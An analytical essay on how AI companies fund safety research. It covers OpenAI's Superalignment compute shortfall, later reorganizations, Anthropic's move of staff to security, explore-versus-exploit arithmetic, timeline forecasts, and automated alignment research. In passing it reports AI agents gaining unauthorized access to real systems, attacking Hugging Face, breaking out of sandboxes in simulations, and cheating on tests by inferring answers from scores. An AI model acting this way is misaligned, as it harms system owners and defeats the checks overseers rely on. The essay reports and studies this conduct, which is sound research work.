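The team published its research on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. The month before, Sutskever had voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. In May 2024, he and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

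Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Five said its problems got worse after the board dispute, while one said they had existed from the start. They believed Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One added that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

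OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work. By Kahn's account, they planned to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. The two people who had led the theoretical work had left the company.

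Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented the company. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike complained about compute under his own name, so the team very probably got much less compute than it expected. The exact amount is harder to establish. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

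Whether that broke the pledge depends on what the pledge meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, it is too low for the first two readings but consistent with the third. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so it could have delivered the rest only by giving it to other teams. To tell whether it did, outsiders would need records of which teams used the compute and for what.

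### Where OpenAI has put safety work since

More safety researchers left after the team closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained by August. This is one former employee's count, and he had left because he no longer trusted the company's leaders. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Mira Murati, while chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. Staff had nine days to run safety tests on GPT-4o before its launch.

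A separate Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. In 2025, its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left that role and became an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had moved all safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo described as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

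In July, OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relayed Wired's report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. The new structure could help safety leads get compute, since their manager also has some say over research. But she must weigh safety against other research goals, so the safety teams have no senior executive who argues only for them.

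In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether those people are still a team. That matters less for the mix of safety work than whether someone compares the risks and can move people between them. On OpenAI's account, that person would presumably be Jain.

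Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. If Kahn's sources were right about Sutskever, a team can lose compute as well as expertise when such a leader leaves, because the successor has to build up the same influence.

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November, however, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside groups that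 would study its models from inside the company.

### Anthropic's temporary move to security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of a large staff move to early April 2026. Anthropic was worried that well-resourced attackers would want its Mythos model, and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls. It published this account on August 31, a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, but the move began before those incidents came to light.

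The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also rotated researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning into safeguards and security work. Its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Here, protective work took priority over products. It may have been easier to justify than Superalignment's work because much of it had a clear end. For example, an engineer can block a computing cluster's outbound traffic by default and then check that the block works. Executives who lend staff to such a job can expect them back within months, but nobody could tell OpenAI's executives when superintelligence alignment would be finished.

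Anthropic also gave up some training progress over safety concerns. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating. In April, it stopped changing its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. After the July disclosures, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. But safety researchers don't necessarily get the machines that a training pause leaves idle.

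### Whether incidents take resources from research

Most of Anthropic's April effort was *operational safety*, which means protecting current systems with methods people largely know how to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers similar work, including sandboxes, monitoring and incident response. Research on an uncertain agenda instead tests whether an unproven idea works at all. An incident creates immediate demand for operational work because the company has to close the gap and may have to tell customers or regulators that it has done so.

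There is some evidence that security work takes people away from research. Anthropic wrote that its security effort superseded other work "including research" where necessary, but didn't say which research. The people it listed came from products, pretraining and reinforcement learning, so safety agendas may have lost little. At OpenAI, two of the three researchers whom the company later fired had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigation took some of their time, but it's unclear what they would have done otherwise.

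Incidents also lead to new research. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the new model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly. The experiment was research because it tested the company's hypothesis that flawed training environments contributed to its incidents, although it was about present systems. Anthropic also added pre-release tests, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

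Research agendas that can explain the latest incident will tend to gain staff and compute, while theoretical work on how to prove a future system safe will probably get nothing. This may be sensible if future failures resemble current ones, but otherwise the company will keep preparing for a repeat of the last incident.

A company can expand its safety staff while its long-term research shrinks. Suppose it has 40 people working on operational safety and 60 on long-term research with uncertain results. After an incident, it moves 50 product engineers and 20 of the researchers into operational safety. The safety staff grows from 100 to 150, but the number doing long-term research falls from 60 to 40.

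### What the published figures count

Figures for safety staff and compute are hard to compare because they count different things. For example, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure that happens to match the 2023 pledge but measures operational safety. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of monitored work, it uses about 17 percent of the combined total, and none of that compute may go to safety research.

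| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI | A promise for four years of work on superintelligence alignment |
| About 1 to 2 percent of compute | New Yorker, via Tech Brew | What the Superalignment team reportedly received |
| About 16 people, down from 30 | Kokotajlo, via Fortune | OpenAI staff on the safety of artificial general intelligence, August 2024 |
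| Under 5 percent of staff | Arb Research, 2025 | Safety teams at each of five large companies |
| About 150 people | Anthropic | Product engineers on temporary security, reliability and privacy work, 2026 |
| About 20 percent extra compute | OpenAI, via Constantin | Overhead for new safety monitoring, August 2026 |

Of the three figures on current resources from 2025 and 2026, only Arb Research's is a share of staff, and it is an outsider's estimate. It includes teams such as safeguards, so the share working on uncertain agendas is presumably smaller. None of the three gives the share of compute that goes to safety research. In its October statement about the firings, printed in full in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that it invests "significant resources" in keeping its models' behaviour possible to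 monitor. That phrase does not show how many people do this work.

### Protected budgets and case-by-case decisions

With a protected budget, a safety lead can plan a year-long experiment and hire people for it. Her work also depends less on a particular executive's support. But machines may stand idle while she prepares her next experiment, and the company can't easily use them for something more urgent. Protection can also keep a failing agenda going, as secure cash may have kept weak cancer drugs in development.

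When executives allocate compute case by case, it goes where they currently think it is most useful. This works well for operational safety, where needs can change within a week, but less well for uncertain research, because a team lead has to defend a distant benefit against revenue and launch dates at every meeting.

A company could combine the two by protecting the total compute for safety research but not each agenda's share. The safety lead would decide every quarter which agendas get the machines, and could stop one without losing its compute to the product teams. She could lend idle machines to other teams if they agreed to return them within, say, a week. The company would have to set the budget as a share of its current compute and provide it on current hardware, or growth would gradually make the budget worthless. It would also need a rule for who can take the machines in an emergency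 and when they must return them.

A company can also promise results instead of resources. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which need people from across the company. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets these goals without seeing its budget. But nobody can promise that an unproven idea will work by a given date, so a company that wants to meet its goals has reason to choose mostly operational ones.

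### What outsiders would need to see

To judge whether a company supports safety research, outsiders would need to know what share of its compute its safety researchers used each quarter. They would also need separate staff numbers for operational safety and for research on uncertain agendas, with anyone on temporary loan identified. The number of refused compute requests would be useful too, since low use could mean that executives refused requests or that researchers asked for little.

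Companies treat their total compute as a commercial secret, but publishing the share that goes to safety research, rounded to the nearest percent, would reveal little about the total. They would also have to publish how they define safety research. Otherwise a company could raise its figure just by counting its monitoring as research, or by including work that makes a product both safer and more useful.

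An independent assessor could check whether safety researchers received the share of compute they were promised. OpenAI's four assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their first assignments concern models and safeguards. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI could extend one of these agreements to its compute records. The assessor would also have to interview safety leads privately, because a lead who expects a refusal may stop asking for compute, leaving no refused requests in the records.

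## How the time left and automated research change the mix

Even a safety lead with a reliable supply of compute has to decide how much of it to use on methods she already understands. *Exploitation* means working on the best line of research known so far, while *exploration* means testing whether another line is better. Exploration gives up results now for a chance of better ones later, so it is worth less as time runs short. For a safety organization, time may run out when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or when AI systems take over the research.

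### Exploring under a deadline

Suppose a known line of research yields 1 unit of benefit a quarter. A new line yields nothing during two quarters of testing. With probability 0.25 it then proves to be worth 3 units a quarter, and otherwise the team drops it and returns to the known line. After the test, the team can expect 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1, or 1.5 units a quarter. With T quarters left, testing pays if

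1.5(T − 2) > T,

which means that more than six quarters must remain. With four quarters left, the team would expect 3 units from testing and 4 from the known line. With twelve left, it would expect 15 and 12.

If the test takes half a quarter, it is worth running when more than one and a half quarters remain. Doubling the value of the new line lowers the threshold less, to 3.6 quarters for the original two-quarter test. The director could also assign two of the twelve researchers to the test while the other ten continue the known line. If two people can finish the test in the same two quarters, it is worth running when more than about 2.7 quarters remain.

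The thresholds rise if results take time to use. If a company needs two more quarters to build a finding into its models, research done in the last two quarters comes too late to help, and the original test is worth running only if more than eight quarters are left.

The director probably won't know how much time she has. If she thinks either four or twelve quarters are left, and results are useful immediately, the original test is worth running unless she is more than 75 percent sure that only four are left.

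### Quick work and slow theory

People who expect powerful AI soon often prefer work that companies can use right away. Google DeepMind's safety team and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research both favour such work. A monitor that catches next year's models misbehaving could protect people even if nobody fully understands those models, whereas a theory may offer no protection until it is finished.

Nesov (2025) replies in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems may finish the theory. These systems, or people working with them, could take up any agenda that somebody has already described clearly. Even a very incomplete agenda could direct them to a problem that people considered important, so people would rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, even the research that MIRI gave up on could be useful if its notes are clear enough for an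 AI system to continue it.

One commenter on the post agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Working on theory also leaves less time for monitoring, interpretability and policy.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good the work would do on that timeline. Suppose a quick project is worth 2 units if powerful AI comes soon and 1 if it comes late, while a theory project is worth 0.3 units if AI comes soon and 3 if it comes late. A research director choosing between them should pick theory unless she thinks the chance that AI comes soon is above 54 percent. If AI systems could finish enough of the theory to make it worth 1.5 units in the "soon" case, that threshold would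 rise to 80 percent. If she were certain that AI was coming soon, she should pick theory only if the AI systems' work would make it worth more than 2 units.

### How much time forecasters expect

Forecasts that the AI Futures Project published three months apart show how uncertain the timing is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead gave it a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, assuming AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

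In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Halstead had previously given a one-in-five chance that even automated coding would take until after January 2035, but now expected automated research by the end of 2027.

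Lifland and his co-authors changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts like these greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasters' trends predict. His data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail. The November forecast relies on an estimate about Anthropic, so both sides could be right about the companies they studied.

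The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but not far below. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case AI takes longer. With those odds, the director with either four or twelve quarters left should run the two-quarter test. She should also run it if she is 70 percent sure of the shorter deadline, so people who disagree about 2027 may still agree about the test.

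According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. Christiano thought ARC might need about that long to find out that its bet on theoretical research had failed. He also wants AI developers to pause, which would give slow research more time.

### Problems with a score

AI agents have had their clearest successes on problems where a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in compute and API calls.

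The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out test answers from small changes in their score. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar system on ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and got a score from a separate program. Another model first checked the code for rule-breaking.

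Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result),

or the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 80, 50 and 20 percent on three benchmarks scores 43 percent overall, while one that achieves 80, 50 and 0 scores zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing a failure on just one benchmark.

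The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The methods were also effective on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a safety measure that covered only the ten failures, while the released model had closed 72 percent.

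For comparison, 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the human ideas averaged 20 percent. But the best human idea was much closer to Claude's best method, which did 20 percent better, according to Anthropic.

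Anthropic views this more as evidence for a workflow in which agents find promising methods and people refine them than as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' top method was selected from roughly 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was.

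Chen and colleagues also started new agent runs from the human ideas, which didn't improve the results. But Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different general direction made progress much faster, so it is unclear how much agents benefit from people choosing their starting points.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no program could score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits and separate GPU time to answer each question and write a paper, which one of the original authors then reviewed. The agents couldn't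 look up the answers, and the reviewers knew the questions unusually well.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' own. But they gave up on hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers criticized the drafts repeatedly, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent, so a shortage of credits doesn't explain why they stopped exploring so early.

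The team saw many of the same problems when it repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are still a very small sample, since agents that succeed 75% of the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of failing twice in a row. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some of the project's leaders had publicly doubted that runaway AI self-improvement was imminent.

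A likely explanation for the results is that the agents working on known failures got a fairly trustworthy score after every half-hour experiment, while the others had to judge for themselves whether their research was any good. A difference in models can't be the cause, because the agents in both main experiments ran on Opus 4.8.

### Cheap labour and scarce judgement

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in API inference, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time, although this excludes the cost of GPUs.

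Once labour is this cheap, compute is more likely to limit the work. The 150 half-hour training runs for one failure need only 75 GPU-hours. But some harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each of the 150 attempts needed eight GPUs for three days, the search would take 86,400 GPU-hours. A safety lead who has to defend her compute every quarter might not get that much.

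Expert judgement is also hard to expand. The agents in the ten-failure study wrote 1,601 short papers describing their methods. At an hour each, one person would need 40 full-time weeks to read them. People must choose the benchmarks too, and a poor choice can waste the whole search. For example, when agents optimized a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize.

Many alignment questions have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that human approval doesn't show that an answer to such a question is correct, so agents could make systematic errors that nobody notices. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skills carry over to harder ones, or use scalable oversight to break hard tasks into parts that people can check. A director who plans to leave slow theoretical work for AI systems to finish is therefore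 probably relying on progress in scalable oversight too, and may need to assign people to that first.

Formal mathematics may be easier to hand over to AI systems, because a computer can check a proof. In *AI #196* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If this report is right, AI systems might be able to finish some theoretical agendas once people state the theorems to prove. People would still have to decide whether those theorems are relevant to the safety of real systems.

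Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people for vaguer, riskier work, but it could also draw people away from that work. Suppose two projects each take a researcher ten weeks. The one with a clear score takes six weeks of trying out methods and four of designing tests and judging results. The one without takes two weeks of trying out methods and eight of judgement. If agents cut the time spent trying out methods by 90 percent, the scored project would take 4.6 weeks and the other 8.2. A director who compares results per researcher would then have reason to move people to the scored project, even though it now needs less of their time.

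Agendas like ARC's could lose staff this way without anybody finding a flaw in the agendas. The director could reserve some people for questions that agents can't yet score. She could also ask a few of them to turn a vague question into a good test, and agents could then do much of the remaining work.

### What would settle how far this goes

Researchers could repeat the experiment with unpublished papers on perhaps 20 safety questions, including theoretical ones. Reviewers would get human and AI drafts without knowing which were which. If they rejected all 20 AI drafts, the agents' true success rate would very probably be below 14 percent. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to test more papers with newer models, since a result for Opus 4.8 may soon be out of date.

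Human researchers should work on the ten known failures with the same 48 hours, compute and scores as the agents, and a third group should combine people and agents. The organizers should then train the winning models much more on other tasks and test them again, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements would last through such training.

Researchers could also test Nesov's idea. They could take an agenda on which people have recently made unpublished progress, give half the AI agents the notes from before that progress, and give the other half only a one-sentence description of the goal. If the agents with the notes got no further than the others, starting slow theory now for AI systems to finish later would look much less useful.

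Safety organizations could measure how automation changes their staffing by recording the hours people spend on agendas with and without a clear score, starting before they introduce agents. They could then see whether people spend the time that agents save on agendas without a clear score or on more benchmarks. If it goes to benchmarks, the director may have to protect staff time for the other agendas.
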